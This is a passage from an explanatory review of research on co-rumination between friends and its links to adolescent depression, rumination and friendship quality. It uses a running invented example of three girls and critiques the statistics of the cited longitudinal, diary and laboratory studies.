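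The step from co-rumination to solitary rumination has fairly consistent support, but whether distress leads back to co-rumination is unsettled. Rose and colleagues found a loop in which symptoms also led to more co-rumination, unlike in the two-year study. In a six-month study of 496 adolescents, depression and co-rumination each predicted the other, which supports the loop. Van Zalk and Tillfors also cite research in which socially anxious girls came to ruminate more and, through that, to co-ruminate more, a direction Felton and colleagues didn't find.

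Co-rumination can have an indirect effect on depression even when studies detect no overall effect. One possible reason is that a benefit through friendship offsets the harm through brooding, as it nearly did in the Nanning survey. Another is that tests of an indirect effect can detect smaller effects than tests of the total effect can. The studies above can't distinguish between these explanations.

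*Rumination Reconsidered*, a theoretical preprint, questions whether the private and social parts can be clearly separated. It proposes a Dynamic Interpersonal Model of Rumination, in which people's relationships shape their rumination and their rumination shapes their relationships. After a night of brooding, Nora might be short with Beth at breakfast, notice that Beth seems hurt, and start to brood about that friendship too. If loops like this run within a day, questionnaires six months apart will record only their long-term effects, and the order in which the scores change may reveal little about how the process works.

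### What kind of talk, and over what medium

Some ways of going over a problem with a friend may be worse than others. In Bastin's 2014 study, adolescents who co-brooded more tended to have more depressive symptoms three months later, while those who co-reflected more tended to have fewer. Both results held when the researchers controlled for earlier symptoms and solitary rumination. Oddly, neither kind of talk was associated with symptoms measured at the same time.

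Bastin and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate this with 313 adolescents aged 9 to 17 over two months, and found the pattern only in girls. Girls who co-brooded more had more symptoms both at the time and later, and girls who co-reflected more had fewer. The researchers also expected co-brooding to harm friendships and co-reflection to improve them. Girls and boys who co-reflected more did have better friendships, but only when both were measured at the same time, so this could mean that good friends find it easier to think a problem through together.

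If these results are right, Beth can keep helping Nora understand why Kate went quiet, as long as she stops suggesting disasters that might follow. But adolescents who co-reflect usually co-brood as well, and co-reflection appears to benefit those who do much more of it than others who co-brood as much. The study also kept only pupils whose best friend stayed the same, so it largely leaves out those whose friendships break up, like Nora's with Kate. The pupils it kept were somewhat less depressed at the start than the full sample.

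The medium might matter too. Battaglini, Rnic and colleagues, in *Communication modality matters*, followed 109 Canadian adolescents for up to two years as they moved to high school. In each round, they filled in a co-rumination questionnaire once each for talk in person, by text, by phone and on social media. They co-ruminated most in person. Those who co-ruminated more by phone at the start had a worse course of depressive symptoms, but those who co-ruminated more by text had a better one. Adolescents who co-ruminated more in person began with better friendships, which then declined more.

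Battaglini and colleagues had expected similar results for text and phone, so any explanation of these differences comes after the fact. One possibility is that a text leaves time to think, while two people on a phone call can heighten each other's fears without a pause. The study also looked at two outcomes for each of four media in a small sample, whose members completed fewer than four of the six rounds on average. The decline in friendship might not come from co-rumination. Very close friendships can lose more closeness than distant ones, and starting high school separates many close friends. The pandemic also began partway through the study, and reported co-rumination rose in person as well as by phone and on social media.

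Social media might instead affect how much adolescents co-ruminate. Physician's Weekly summarizes a study of 1,205 adolescents in the northeastern United States, with an average age of nearly 13, who answered three times between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017. Those who used social media more each day went on to co-ruminate more, and those who co-ruminated more went on to have more internalizing symptoms. The three rounds allowed the study to measure each step after the one before. The indirect effect of social media use through co-rumination was significant for anxiety. However, Battaglini and colleagues cite a study in which co-rumination on Facebook didn't predict depressive symptoms six months later.

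### When a supportive friend helps less, or more

Young people with a supportive best friend are normally less distressed. *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* (2025) examines whether this holds when the friends co-ruminate a lot. The researchers questioned 187 Dutch adolescents at the end of primary school, when they were nearly 12, and again in secondary school, when they were about 13.

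In their model, the link between support and distress could vary with co-rumination. The slope for support was b₁ + b₃ × co-rumination, where b₁ is the slope at an average level of co-rumination and b₃ is the change in slope for each extra point of co-rumination. Support went with less distress at average co-rumination, so b₁ was negative. But b₃ was +0.06 for both depression and perceived stress, so this link weakened as co-rumination rose. At very high levels of co-rumination, the slope for stress became positive, so pupils with more supportive friends were more stressed.

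The result for stress is fairly clear (95% interval 0.03 to 0.08), but the one for depression only just reached significance (0.00 to 0.11). The change of sign is less certain, because few pupils have very high scores and the model fits a straight line based mostly on everyone else's. But it fits with research that Malamut and Andrews cite, in which support from friends sometimes worsened the effects of stressful events.

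The study also can't show whether support and co-rumination came before the distress, because the researchers measured them only in the second round, at the same time as the distress they wanted to explain. The first round let them control for earlier distress, but a pupil who became stressed during the first year of secondary school might have turned to her friend and co-ruminated because of it.

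Co-rumination may help protect socially anxious adolescents against depressive symptoms. Van Zalk and Tillfors reasoned that these adolescents have trouble making friends, so a friend who will discuss a problem at length could relieve their loneliness and let them practice talking to people. They focused on online friends, whom anxious adolescents may find easier to approach. Social anxiety predicted later depressive symptoms, but among the more socially anxious adolescents this link was weaker for those who co-ruminated more. Co-rumination made no such difference for the less anxious.

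This finding makes sense. Without co-rumination, someone like Nora, who has several friends, might spend the evening watching television with Beth, while an isolated boy might spend it alone with the same worries. Still, the evidence comes from one study with some puzzling features. The original pupils never invited more than 0.4 online friends each on average, and the questions referred only to "my friend", so it is unclear how many pupils had an online friendship in mind. The reported numbers of girls are also inconsistent. They rise by 153, from 205 among the original 423 pupils to 358 after online friends joined, but only 103 online friends joined.

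### Why researchers concentrate on adolescents

Researchers study adolescents this much mainly because depression becomes common at their age. By the end of adolescence, up to 28% of girls and 14% of boys have had a depressive episode. Adolescents also spend less time with their families and increasingly turn to friends when they are upset, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. These conversations and depressive symptoms therefore become more common over the same years, which is a reason to investigate a connection but doesn't show that there is one.

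Mendle (2026), in *Interpersonal motivations in adolescent rumination*, offers a reason why girls in particular might keep going over a problem they could solve. Mendle suggests that many girls find solutions but reject them, because acting on them could anger someone or upset a group of friends. This differs from psychologists' usual view that people who ruminate are bad at finding solutions. Nora, for example, knows she could ask Kate what is wrong, but rejects the idea because Kate might say something unbearable or tell the others that Nora is making a scene, and then the summer trip really would be off. By continuing to think about it instead, Nora feels worse but avoids a conflict.

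Mendle argues that this peace reinforces the rumination, which becomes a habit over the years. She adds that the girls' caution may be quite realistic, given how harshly adolescents can treat someone who breaks a social rule. If she is right, teaching Nora to list possible solutions won't help much. Nora would need practice at raising a difficult subject with Kate, or reason to believe that their friendship could survive it.

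Mendle's argument is about solitary rumination, but it extends naturally to co-rumination. Talking to Beth lets Nora avoid confronting Kate, just as ruminating alone does, and also brings her sympathy and a closer friendship. Mendle notes that researchers had already identified closeness and support as rewards for co-rumination. But nobody has established what adolescents ruminate about, let alone whether they reject good solutions for the sake of harmony. Mendle expects the pattern to vary between cultures, and it might be less confined to girls where everyone is under pressure to keep the peace.

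Adults may also be at risk. Most of the follow-up studies recruited only adolescents, but the meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues found a stronger link between co-rumination and depression in adults than in adolescents.

### What the order of events leaves open

Measuring co-rumination before symptoms rules out only the simplest form of reverse causation. Something else may still cause both. For example, a tendency to worry or her parents' slow separation could lead a girl to co-ruminate in September and be depressed in March. Comparing identical twins can remove the influence of genes and a shared home, but not the influence of friends and troubles the twins don't share.

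Controlling for earlier symptoms only partly removes their influence, because questionnaires measure them imperfectly. Suppose Nora's September score understates how low she was. Her high co-rumination score then provides some of the missing information, so it helps predict her mood in March even if the talking did nothing. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that co-rumination correlates at .25 with pupils' true mood in September, that true mood correlates at .70 between September and March, and that 85% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects true mood. Even if co-rumination has no causal effect, the formula above then gives it a coefficient of about .03, almost as large as the .04 in the Swedish data. The two-year results for clinical depression are harder to explain by measurement error, though it could still inflate them.

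Changes of best friend also make the results harder to interpret. In the study by Van Zalk and Tillfors, 351 of the 526 adolescents named no stable best friend across the rounds. And nearly all these coefficients compare pupils with one another, so they can't establish whether individual pupils feel worse in months when they co-ruminate more than usual.

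## Whether the same person feels worse when co-ruminating more

Nora might want to know whether talking to Beth less for a month would cheer her up. She would have to find out whether she is sadder in the months when she talks to Beth more. She can't learn this by comparing herself with other pupils.

Co-rumination can have a between-person association with symptoms, a within-person association, or both. In a between-person association, people who co-ruminate more than others have more symptoms. In a within-person association, a person has more symptoms when she co-ruminates more than she usually does.

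### Two girls over three months

In an invented example, Nora and a classmate, Iris, rate their co-rumination from 1 to 5 and their sadness from 0 to 10 at the end of each month.

| | September | October | November | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's co-rumination | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Nora's sadness | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Iris's co-rumination | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Iris's sadness | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |

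Nora co-ruminated more than Iris every month and was always sadder. Across all six pairs of scores, co-rumination and sadness correlate at .90. But Nora co-ruminated much less in November than in October and was exactly as sad, while Iris co-ruminated more and was no sadder. Within each girl's own scores, the correlation is zero.

A line fitted through all six points has a slope of 1.57, so it predicts that Nora's sadness should have fallen by about a point and a half between October and November. It goes wrong because its slope is a blend:

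b = p × b(between) + (1 − p) × b(within)

Here p is the share of the variation in co-rumination that comes from differences between people. The girls' averages differ by 2 points of co-rumination and about 3.7 points of sadness, so the between-person slope is 1.83. The within-person slope is zero and p is 6/7, so the overall slope is 1.57. Whether talking less would help a girl depends on the within-person slope, so in this example it would not change her sadness. To estimate the two slopes separately, researchers use each person's average co-rumination as one predictor and how far the person is above or below that average at each time as another.

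The within-person slope has the advantage that nothing constant about Nora can distort it. Her temperament can't explain why October differed from November, and a lasting need for other people's approval can't either. Obraztsova examined this need as a vulnerability to depression and found it more common among students who co-ruminate.

This link within one person is still only an association, since a bad month could make Nora both sadder and more talkative. If talking helps, its benefit could offset the effect of the bad month and leave a slope of zero. And if years of co-rumination had slowly raised Nora's usual level of sadness, three months of scores wouldn't show it, because the harm would already be part of her average.

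### The Dutch study

*More benefits than costs* (2026), a study from Utrecht University, separated the two associations in 510 Dutch adolescents who answered four rounds of questionnaires. One group was 11.6 years old on average and half boys, and the other was 17.8 on average and about a quarter boys. They reported their depressive symptoms, how much they co-ruminated with their closest friend, and how good that friendship was.

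As in the earlier surveys, adolescents who generally co-ruminated more than others had more depressive symptoms and better friendships. When adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, they also rated the friendship more highly than usual, but they were no more depressed. Within individuals, the researchers found no predictive effects from one round to a later one, and so no sign of a loop like the one Rose and colleagues reported in girls in 2007.

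The researchers also considered that a better friendship might hide some of the harm, as it could have done in the Nanning survey. They measured friendship quality alongside symptoms, so they could look for this. They still concluded that the harm may not reflect changes within a person.

They also suggest that co-rumination may do more good than harm. The evidence that it does little harm seems stronger than the evidence that it helps. The within-person benefit is an association between measures from the same round, and Nora may talk to Beth more when the two of them are getting on well. More co-rumination predicted neither a better friendship nor worse symptoms later.

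A 2026 doctoral dissertation, *It's nice to have a friend*, also found more evidence linking problem talk to friendship quality than to internalizing problems. Friends' depressive symptoms did not predict adolescents' own, which counts against the idea that depression spreads from friend to friend. The two projects come from the same university and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

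### An average effect and the people around it

DiGiovanni and colleagues had found a different result for symptoms in a larger study, *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021), which followed 1,504 adolescents through seven rounds over four years. On average, adolescents reported more anxiety, more depression and more closeness with friends in rounds when they co-ruminated more than usual for them. The Dutch study also measured same-round associations, so the two results for depression conflict directly.

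The adolescents also differed from one another by more than chance would explain. When they co-ruminated more, some felt more anxious and depressed but no closer to their friends, while others felt closer without feeling more anxious or depressed. Adolescents whose anxiety and depression rose most steeply with co-rumination had a smaller increase in closeness than the rest.

Even if adolescents are, on average, somewhat more depressed at times when they co-ruminate more, a large minority could feel better at those times. How many do depends on how much the link varies between adolescents. Suppose each adolescent has their own within-person slope, and the slopes follow a bell curve. If the average slope equals one standard deviation of that curve, about 16% of adolescents will have a slope in the opposite direction. If it equals half a standard deviation, about 31% will.

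The link between co-rumination and solitary rumination varied much less from person to person. A later analysis of what appear to be the same adolescents found that 97% of them ruminated more at times when they co-ruminated more. If the slopes follow a bell curve, their average is nearly two standard deviations above zero. The link was stronger in boys and grew stronger over the years. But the adolescents differed a good deal in whether they were also more depressed or anxious when they co-ruminated more. Perhaps a closer friendship makes up for the rumination in some people, or perhaps some of what was counted as rumination was useful thinking.

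It would be hard to tell Nora which kind of person she is, because with seven questionnaires from one person, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of .4 in either direction. A statistical model that uses all 1,504 adolescents can show that their correlations vary more than chance would produce, but its estimate for any one of them can still be quite uncertain.

Tilton-Weaver and Rose (2023) also found that some high co-ruminators seemed to be doing well. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar combinations of scores. According to the summary in *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, some high co-ruminators had more support and more depressive symptoms, while others had more support and fewer symptoms.

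These profiles fit well with DiGiovanni's results, but they compare people with one another. Someone in the happier group may have been cheerful for other reasons and might have been happier still with less co-rumination. Only the repeated measurements show how each person's symptoms changed as their own habits did.

### Days of more co-rumination

An adolescent who fills in a questionnaire every six months has to sum up weeks of conversations from memory. In a diary study, people answer every day, so researchers can compare a person's mood each day with that day's conversations.

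In the most relevant diary study, *The link between co-rumination and mood problems in victimized adolescents*, Malamut and Laninga-Wijnen surveyed 1,669 Finnish pupils in seventh to ninth grade about each of 15 consecutive school days. The pupils reported whether other pupils had victimized them, whether they had co-ruminated about it with friends, and how they felt. The researchers could then compare days of victimization with and without co-rumination, which removes much of the problem that people have more to discuss when something has gone wrong.

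Pupils' moods were no worse on days when they were victimized and co-ruminated than on days when they were victimized and didn't. The usual association did appear between pupils, as those who had co-ruminated about victimization at least once had more mood problems than victimized pupils who never talked to friends about it. Part of that difference may come from how the groups were defined, because pupils who were victimized on more days had more chances to co-ruminate at least once.

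Pupils may have their longest talks with friends on their worst days, which could hide a benefit of co-ruminating. When Malamut and Laninga-Wijnen controlled for how intense the victimization was, pupils were less depressed on days when they co-ruminated than on days when they talked to a friend without co-ruminating. This result comes from a sensitivity analysis, a check on the main results, so it needs replication.

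Diary studies of students have been less reassuring. Obraztsova asked 309 university students to report for seven days on co-rumination about a stressor with their closest confidant. Daily co-rumination was associated with more negative mood and greater satisfaction with the relationship, but not with depressive symptoms at the start of the study or a month later. She also describes a 2012 diary study by White and Shih, in which co-rumination with a close confidant predicted a rise in college students' depressed mood within the same day. These findings are compatible, since a conversation can worsen someone's mood for an evening without leading to depression.

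Co-rumination could also change how people react to other things. *Co-Rumination as a Moderator* cites studies in which stress and daily support seeking were associated with more depressive symptoms among adolescents who co-ruminated a lot. On this view, co-ruminating might harm Nora by making an ordinary bad day upset her more than it upsets Iris. A study that only measures whether she feels worse on days when she talks more could miss that.

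The daily link with solitary rumination is clearer. In *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition*, Kovács, Kocsel and colleagues (2025) analysed ten evenings of reports from 178 university students, most of them women. They measured perseverative cognition, meaning rumination and worry, with one question about dwelling on feelings and problems and one about things that could happen. On days when students co-ruminated more than usual, they also dwelt and worried more than usual (a correlation of .39). The correlation between students' average levels of the two was only .20. The within-person association can therefore be larger than the between-person one, the reverse of the pattern in the invented table.

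About 43% of the variation in the students' daily co-rumination was between people. The rest was day-to-day change within the same person, so a diary is well suited to finding within-person effects. The .39 may be somewhat too high, though, because a student who spent the evening dwelling on a problem with a friend could truthfully report "dwelling on my feelings and problems" that day. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't exclude this.

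They couldn't test which came first because they measured co-rumination only on the 34% of evenings when a student had discussed a problem with someone close. But they cite a 2019 study of adolescents in which co-rumination predicted more rumination the next day, while rumination didn't predict more co-rumination. The longer studies also found that co-rumination preceded rumination. If rumination then lowers mood, people should feel at least slightly worse when they co-ruminate more, unless the company or closeness offsets the effect.

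### When the problem is political

The link DiGiovanni found between co-rumination about politics and political action is also within-person. It comes from four rounds of questionnaires and a 28-day diary.

So the link can't be explained only by politically engaged people both talking and acting more. But election news could still have prompted someone to phone a friend and sign a petition on the same evening. Kovács and colleagues also mention a suggestion by DiGiovanni and co-workers that the bad feelings in these conversations may help lead people to act together. The link with action probably doesn't apply to Nora, because there is no collective action for her to take about Kate.

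### Why the results might conflict

| Study | Participants | Timing | Association with co-rumination over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More benefits than costs* | 510 adolescents | Four rounds | Better friendship, no difference in depressive symptoms |
| DiGiovanni and colleagues | 1,504 adolescents | Seven rounds over four years | More anxiety, depression and closeness |
| Malamut and Laninga-Wijnen | 1,669 adolescents | 15 school days | No worse mood on days of victimization |
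| Obraztsova | 309 students | Seven days | More negative mood, greater relationship satisfaction |
| Kovács and colleagues | 178 students | Ten evenings | More rumination and worry |
| DiGiovanni, on politics | People around the 2024 US election | Four rounds and 28 days | More political action |

Sample size could account for much of the conflict over depression. Each person's first answer is needed to establish what is usual for that person, so the information about change comes roughly from the number of people times the number of rounds minus one. That gives 1,530 for the Dutch study and 9,024 for the study by DiGiovanni and colleagues, assuming everyone answered every time. With those numbers, the Dutch study had an 80% chance of detecting a within-person correlation of about .07, and the larger study could detect one of about .03. If the true correlation is .05, the Dutch study had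 about an even chance of missing it. (Missing answers and differences between individuals would make both studies less sensitive than this.)

If that is the explanation, the studies don't disagree by much. A within-person correlation of .05 would mean that adolescents feel, on average, very slightly worse in months when they co-ruminate more. That average would still be consistent with much steeper slopes for the minority of adolescents who have them.

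The larger study's result might also be an effect of age. Over four years, many adolescents come to co-ruminate more and become more depressed, and the two changes may be unrelated. Beth would then be below her own average on both measures at 13 and above it on both at 16, so her scores would show a within-person association unless the researchers removed the age trend. A 15-day diary hardly has this problem, because age-related changes over such a short period are small.

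The participants also differed in age, averaging about 13 in the larger study and nearly 12 and nearly 18 in the two Dutch groups. Co-rumination may do the most harm between about 12 and 18, when girls' depression becomes much more common. But the older Dutch group was mostly girls, so a strong effect in late adolescence should have shown up there.

The choice of outcome explains less. DiGiovanni and colleagues measured anxiety, which the Dutch study didn't, but they also found an association with depression. Outcomes matter more when we compare the questionnaires with the diaries. A low mood after an evening's talk may be gone by morning, and a questionnaire months later would miss it. The time between measurements matters for the same reason. If the effect of a conversation lasts a day or two, even a large study with rounds months apart will find that co-rumination doesn't predict how people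 feel in the next round.

A better observational study would combine both timescales. It might follow 1,000 adolescents from age 12 to 17 and ask each to keep a 28-day diary every year. If they discussed problems as often as the Hungarian students did, on about a third of days, each year's diaries would include around 9,500 days of problem talk, enough to detect a within-person correlation of about .03. The adolescents would report their mood before the conversation, afterwards and the next morning, along with what had happened, how bad it was and which friend they had talked to. Repeating the diary would show whether those who seemed to be harmed one year were harmed again the next. If they weren't, the individual differences would be of little use for advice.

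Even this wouldn't fully separate the effect of the talking from the effect of the trouble that prompted it. To do that, researchers would have to change how much people co-ruminate. On randomly chosen days, they could send Nora a message asking her to stop discussing Kate after ten minutes and do something else with Beth. Because the days are random, bad news would fall about equally often on days with and without a message, so a difference in her mood the next morning would be evidence about the conversation itself. To test whether harm builds up slowly, researchers would have to assign some pupils to receive such messages for a whole school year and others to receive none. If the first group ended the year less depressed, the between-person association might reflect harm that month-to-month comparisons are too short to detect.

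## Conversations between friends in the laboratory

Researchers have changed how much friends co-ruminate in the laboratory, but only for eight minutes. They tell some pairs of friends to go over a problem again and again, and compare them with pairs who talk as they like. Other laboratory studies record or observe conversations without trying to change them, which still avoids relying on anyone's memory of what was said.

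### How friends keep a problem going

Rose and colleagues observed 314 pairs of adolescent friends for *An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships* (2014). They wanted to know what keeps friends talking about a problem from one remark to the next. In co-ruminating pairs, when one friend said something about a problem, the other tended to reply with a question or a supportive remark, and these replies drew out more talk about it.

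Good friends are expected to ask about each other's problems, and these questions can keep them talking about one problem all evening without either of them deciding to. For example, if Nora says that Kate's last text was cold, Beth naturally asks what was cold about it. Nora has to reread the text to answer, and then she has something new to report.

Small differences in how well a reply keeps the subject going can add up. Suppose that each of Beth's replies leads Nora to say something more about Kate with probability q, and that otherwise they change the subject. The expected number of further remarks is q/(1 − q). With q at .8 that is 4 remarks, and with q at .9 it is 9. (The probabilities are invented.)

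In *Girls’ and Boys’ Problem Talk*, Rose, Smith and colleagues (2016) also observed 314 pairs of friends, probably the same ones, in two age groups averaging 13 and 16. Girls talked about problems more than boys did, and they gave more positive and engaged replies. The difference between girls and boys in surveys therefore doesn't come only from how they fill in questionnaires.

The 2014 study also analyzed the five characteristics in Rose's definition separately. Talking about problems at length, rehashing them, speculating about them and encouraging each other to continue were all associated with better friendships, while dwelling on negative feelings was associated with internalizing symptoms. If this is right, the benefit and the harm in the trade-off hypothesis come from different parts of the conversation, and friends might be able to keep the benefit without the harm. It might also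 help explain why questionnaire scores correlate so much more strongly with friendship than with symptoms, since only one of the questionnaire's nine content areas is about negative feelings.

But depressed adolescents have more negative feelings to dwell on, so the dwelling may just be a symptom of their depression. The division also doesn't quite match the one between co-brooding and co-reflection. Bastin and colleagues count guessing at all the bad things that might happen as co-brooding, but it is also a form of speculation, which was associated with better friendships in this study.

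### Stress hormones after problem talk

*The Relationship between Cortisol and Social Stress in Late Adolescent Girls' Friendships* (Byrd-Craven, 2007) examines co-rumination and cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress and that researchers can measure in saliva. Byrd-Craven gave questionnaires to 206 college women, then randomly assigned some of them either to discuss a problem with a friend or to do a nonsocial task. Friends who co-ruminated more had higher cortisol afterwards than both friends who co-ruminated less and women who did the other task. The link was again clearest for dwelling on negative feelings. Most of the conversations were about romantic relationships and friendships with other women.

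The researchers randomly assigned which women discussed a problem, but not which of them co-ruminated about it. Women with worse problems would probably dwell on them more and also have higher cortisol, even if the dwelling didn't raise it. Temperament could also affect both, because the questionnaires showed that women who often felt negative emotions were more likely to co-ruminate. In 2008, Byrd-Craven and co-workers published an article, apparently from this research, titled *Co-ruminating increases stress hormone levels in women*, but the design doesn't support that causal claim.

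In 2011 Byrd-Craven and co-workers also measured alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that reflects activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight. According to Live Science's *Bonding Over Problems Can Make Women Anxious*, cortisol and sympathetic activity both rose in friends who dwelt on their problems, but not in those who talked problems over without dwelling on them. This agrees with the 2014 observations, though here too the friends decided for themselves how much to dwell. A short rise in cortisol is also a normal response to effort and doesn't show that a conversation did lasting harm.

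### An experiment with 172 pairs

In *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) describe their experiment as the first to directly control how much friends co-ruminate. They recruited 172 pairs of close friends at a university in the American Midwest. The students were 19 on average, more than three quarters were women, and the friends had known each other for just over two years.

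Each friend first wrote about two current personal problems that didn't involve the other and rated how severe they were. The researchers attached sensors to both friends, who then rested for five minutes in separate rooms. The researchers chose one friend at random as the discloser, who would talk about her more severe problem, and made the other the responder.

The researchers told 90 pairs of friends to stay on topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and discuss negative emotions in depth. They told the other 82 pairs to talk about the problem as they naturally would. Everyone received a card reminding them of the instructions and had three minutes to think. Then the researchers folded back the wall between the two rooms, and the friends talked for eight minutes on camera. Afterwards, the friends separately answered questions about the conversation.

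The instructions worked, as both the friends and trained observers who didn't know which instructions a pair had received reported more co-rumination in the co-rumination condition. However, the paper's table of means seems to swap the labels of self-reported and observed co-rumination. It gives an observed mean of 5.34, but the observers' scale ran from 0 to 5 and the friends' from 1 to 7.

The regression results confirm that the table's labels for self-reports and observers' ratings are swapped. Tudder and colleagues coded the natural condition as −1 and the co-rumination condition as +1, so the difference between the conditions is twice the coefficient. The coefficients are .48 for self-reports and .15 for observers' ratings, which imply differences of .96 and .30. The table shows those differences under the opposite labels. With the labels exchanged, the friends' own ratings averaged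 5.34 in the co-rumination condition and 4.38 in the natural condition, and the observers' ratings averaged 2.70 and 2.40.

Friends in the natural condition also co-ruminated a good deal, rating themselves slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore compares friends who co-ruminated more with friends who co-ruminated somewhat less, so the measured effect is probably smaller than the difference between co-ruminating and not doing so at all.

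Stressed and upset feelings averaged 2.62 in the co-rumination condition and 1.92 in the natural condition, on a scale from 1 to 7. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who was told to co-ruminate would be more upset than a randomly chosen person in the natural condition about 63% of the time. The 2.62 average is still well below the scale's midpoint of 4. Rumination during the conversation differed less, averaging 3.44 in the co-rumination condition and 3.12 in the natural condition.

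The result for rumination is hard to interpret, because one of the four questions asked whether people "kept going over and over the same thing", which the researchers had told one group to do. Another question asked about getting stuck on causes instead of solutions, and the instructions mentioned causes but not solutions. Someone who was just following the instructions would have scored higher on both. The questions about feelings don't repeat the instructions, so they are better evidence of a negative effect.

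### Who paid and who gained

The experiment measured both friends, so it can show whether Nora and Beth would get the same things from a conversation. The averages below are approximate because they are calculated from the published condition means and the regression coefficients. All three scales run from 1 to 7.

| | Discloser, natural | Discloser, co-ruminating | Responder, natural | Responder, co-ruminating |
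|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed and upset | 2.22 | 3.08 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Ruminating during the conversation | 3.53 | 3.63 | 2.71 | 3.25 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | 6.39 | 6.45 | 6.09 | 6.43 |

The bottom row shows perceived partner responsiveness, the relationship benefit that should make up for the distress. Disclosers felt about equally understood in both conditions, and the difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. Responders felt about a third of a point more understood by the discloser when the pair was instructed to co-ruminate (p = .003).

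So disclosers who co-ruminated were more upset and did not clearly feel better understood. On these averages, Nora would be less upset after an ordinary conversation with Beth and would feel just as well understood. Beth, rather than Nora, would feel closer to her friend because they had co-ruminated.

A ceiling effect might hide a benefit for disclosers. They talked to a close friend about their worst problem and already rated that friend 6.39 out of 7 in the natural condition, so the ratings had little room to rise. Ratings of a friend who listens badly might have more room to rise, but these students had chosen which friend to bring.

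Tudder and colleagues suggest that the responder's gain could keep co-rumination going. People tend to see someone who shows emotion as more responsive, and then to disclose more in return. Beth would come away feeling trusted, which would give her a reason to bring her own problem to Nora the next week. The experiment couldn't observe this, because only one friend in each pair had a problem to discuss.

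Responders were also more upset when co-ruminating, and their rumination scores rose by about half a point while disclosers' scores hardly changed. This difference fell just short of significance in the whole sample but was significant among women. If co-rumination spreads distress from one friend to another, we would expect listeners to end up worse off.

The results for men are too uncertain to use. The coefficients imply that instructions to co-ruminate raised male disclosers' upset feelings by about 1.4 points, twice the increase for female disclosers. But the study included only 72 men, about half of them responders, and Tudder and colleagues restrict their conclusions about sex to women.

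### The discloser's first minute

Tudder and colleagues also measured how the friends' hearts and blood vessels reacted. They relied on a theory that distinguishes two responses to stress, both of which make the heart work harder. In a challenge response, people feel able to meet the demands of a situation, so their blood vessels widen and the heart pumps more blood. In a threat response, the demands seem too great, so the vessels stay comparatively narrow and the heart pumps little or no extra blood.

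The main measure was total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow of blood:

resistance = 80 × mean arterial pressure / cardiac output

Suppose that someone's pressure rises from 85 to 100 millimetres of mercury and her heart goes on pumping 5 litres a minute. Her resistance rises from 1,360 to 1,600, an increase of 240. The average increase in the experiment was 234. (The paper prints the formula with pressure multiplied by output and divided by 80, but that would give values below 10, so it must be a slip.)

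Female disclosers showed more signs of threat when instructed to co-ruminate. Based on the coefficients, their resistance rose by about 396 in the co-rumination condition and 243 in the natural condition (p = .030). Female responders' resistance rose less in the co-rumination condition (about 130) than in the natural condition (about 241), though that difference wasn't significant. Across both friends, the instructions made almost no difference to resistance.

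Tudder and colleagues suggest that responders may have found the instructions a relief. Listening to a friend's worst problem is difficult partly because it is hard to know what to say, and responders had a card to follow. If they are right, the experiment underestimates how stressful co-rumination is for a friend who has no card.

The evidence for threat in disclosers has limits too. Cardiac output should also differ between challenge and threat, but it didn't differ between the conditions. The measurements come from the first minute of conversation, right after three minutes spent thinking about the instructions, so they may mostly reflect how a woman feels when she is about to discuss her worst problem on camera. The women who reacted most strongly also calmed down quickly over the following minutes, so the result doesn't show that co-rumination keeps the body under stress.

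Complicated instructions could have been stressful regardless of what they asked people to do. Tudder and colleagues controlled for how demanding people found the instructions and, in a separate analysis, for how much they usually co-ruminate. The difference between disclosers and responders remained in both analyses.

### Whether friends' bodies fall into step

If distress passes from Nora to Beth as they talk, their bodies might begin to respond together. Researchers call this synchrony, or attunement when they study hormones. It means that one friend's level tends to be high when the other's is, which can happen even if neither is especially stressed.

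Rankin, Swearingen-Stanborough and colleagues (2018) found in *The role of co-rumination and adrenocortical attunement* that female friends' cortisol levels were attuned before they began either of two tasks. Pairs who were more attuned at the start later co-ruminated more, and co-rumination predicted attunement afterwards. Rankin and colleagues suggest that attunement may help women bond. The attunement could equally come from shared routines, since friends who arrive together may have eaten the same lunch and taken the same exam, and cortisol varies with the time of day.

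Friends' cortisol can also be attuned when they aren't co-ruminating. *Hormonal contagion*, a study of 101 pairs of female friends, used a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory method for causing social stress. The friends' cortisol was attuned at the beginning and remained so over time in every condition.

The most direct test is *Physiological synchrony in supportive discussions* (2024), which studied 147 pairs of close friends and 113 romantic couples and instructed some of the pairs to co-ruminate. It measured the pre-ejection period, the short delay between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the heart. This delay shortens as the sympathetic nervous system becomes more active. Both friends and couples showed synchrony, friends more than couples. But pairs told to co-ruminate showed no more synchrony than the others, although the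 researchers had expected them to.

A minority of pairs showed negative synchrony, meaning one partner's sympathetic nervous activity tended to fall as the other's rose. One person might calm down because the other has taken on the worry, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

DiGiovanni says in her dissertation's abstract that this research shows co-ruminative conversations "result in" synchrony. That wording is misleading, because supportive conversations without the instructions produced as much synchrony. The finding counts against one version of contagion, in which co-rumination is what synchronizes two people's nervous systems. Co-rumination could still upset both friends, since two people can both become more stressed without their stress rising and falling together.

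### Following a conversation half a minute at a time

An average for a whole conversation can't show whether two friends were co-ruminating at the same moments. *It takes two to co-ruminate* measured this in 85 pairs of close friends, mostly white, female and of college age. The friends talked for eight minutes about a problem one of them had, then watched the recording. For every 30 seconds of the recording, each friend rated their own contribution to the co-rumination.

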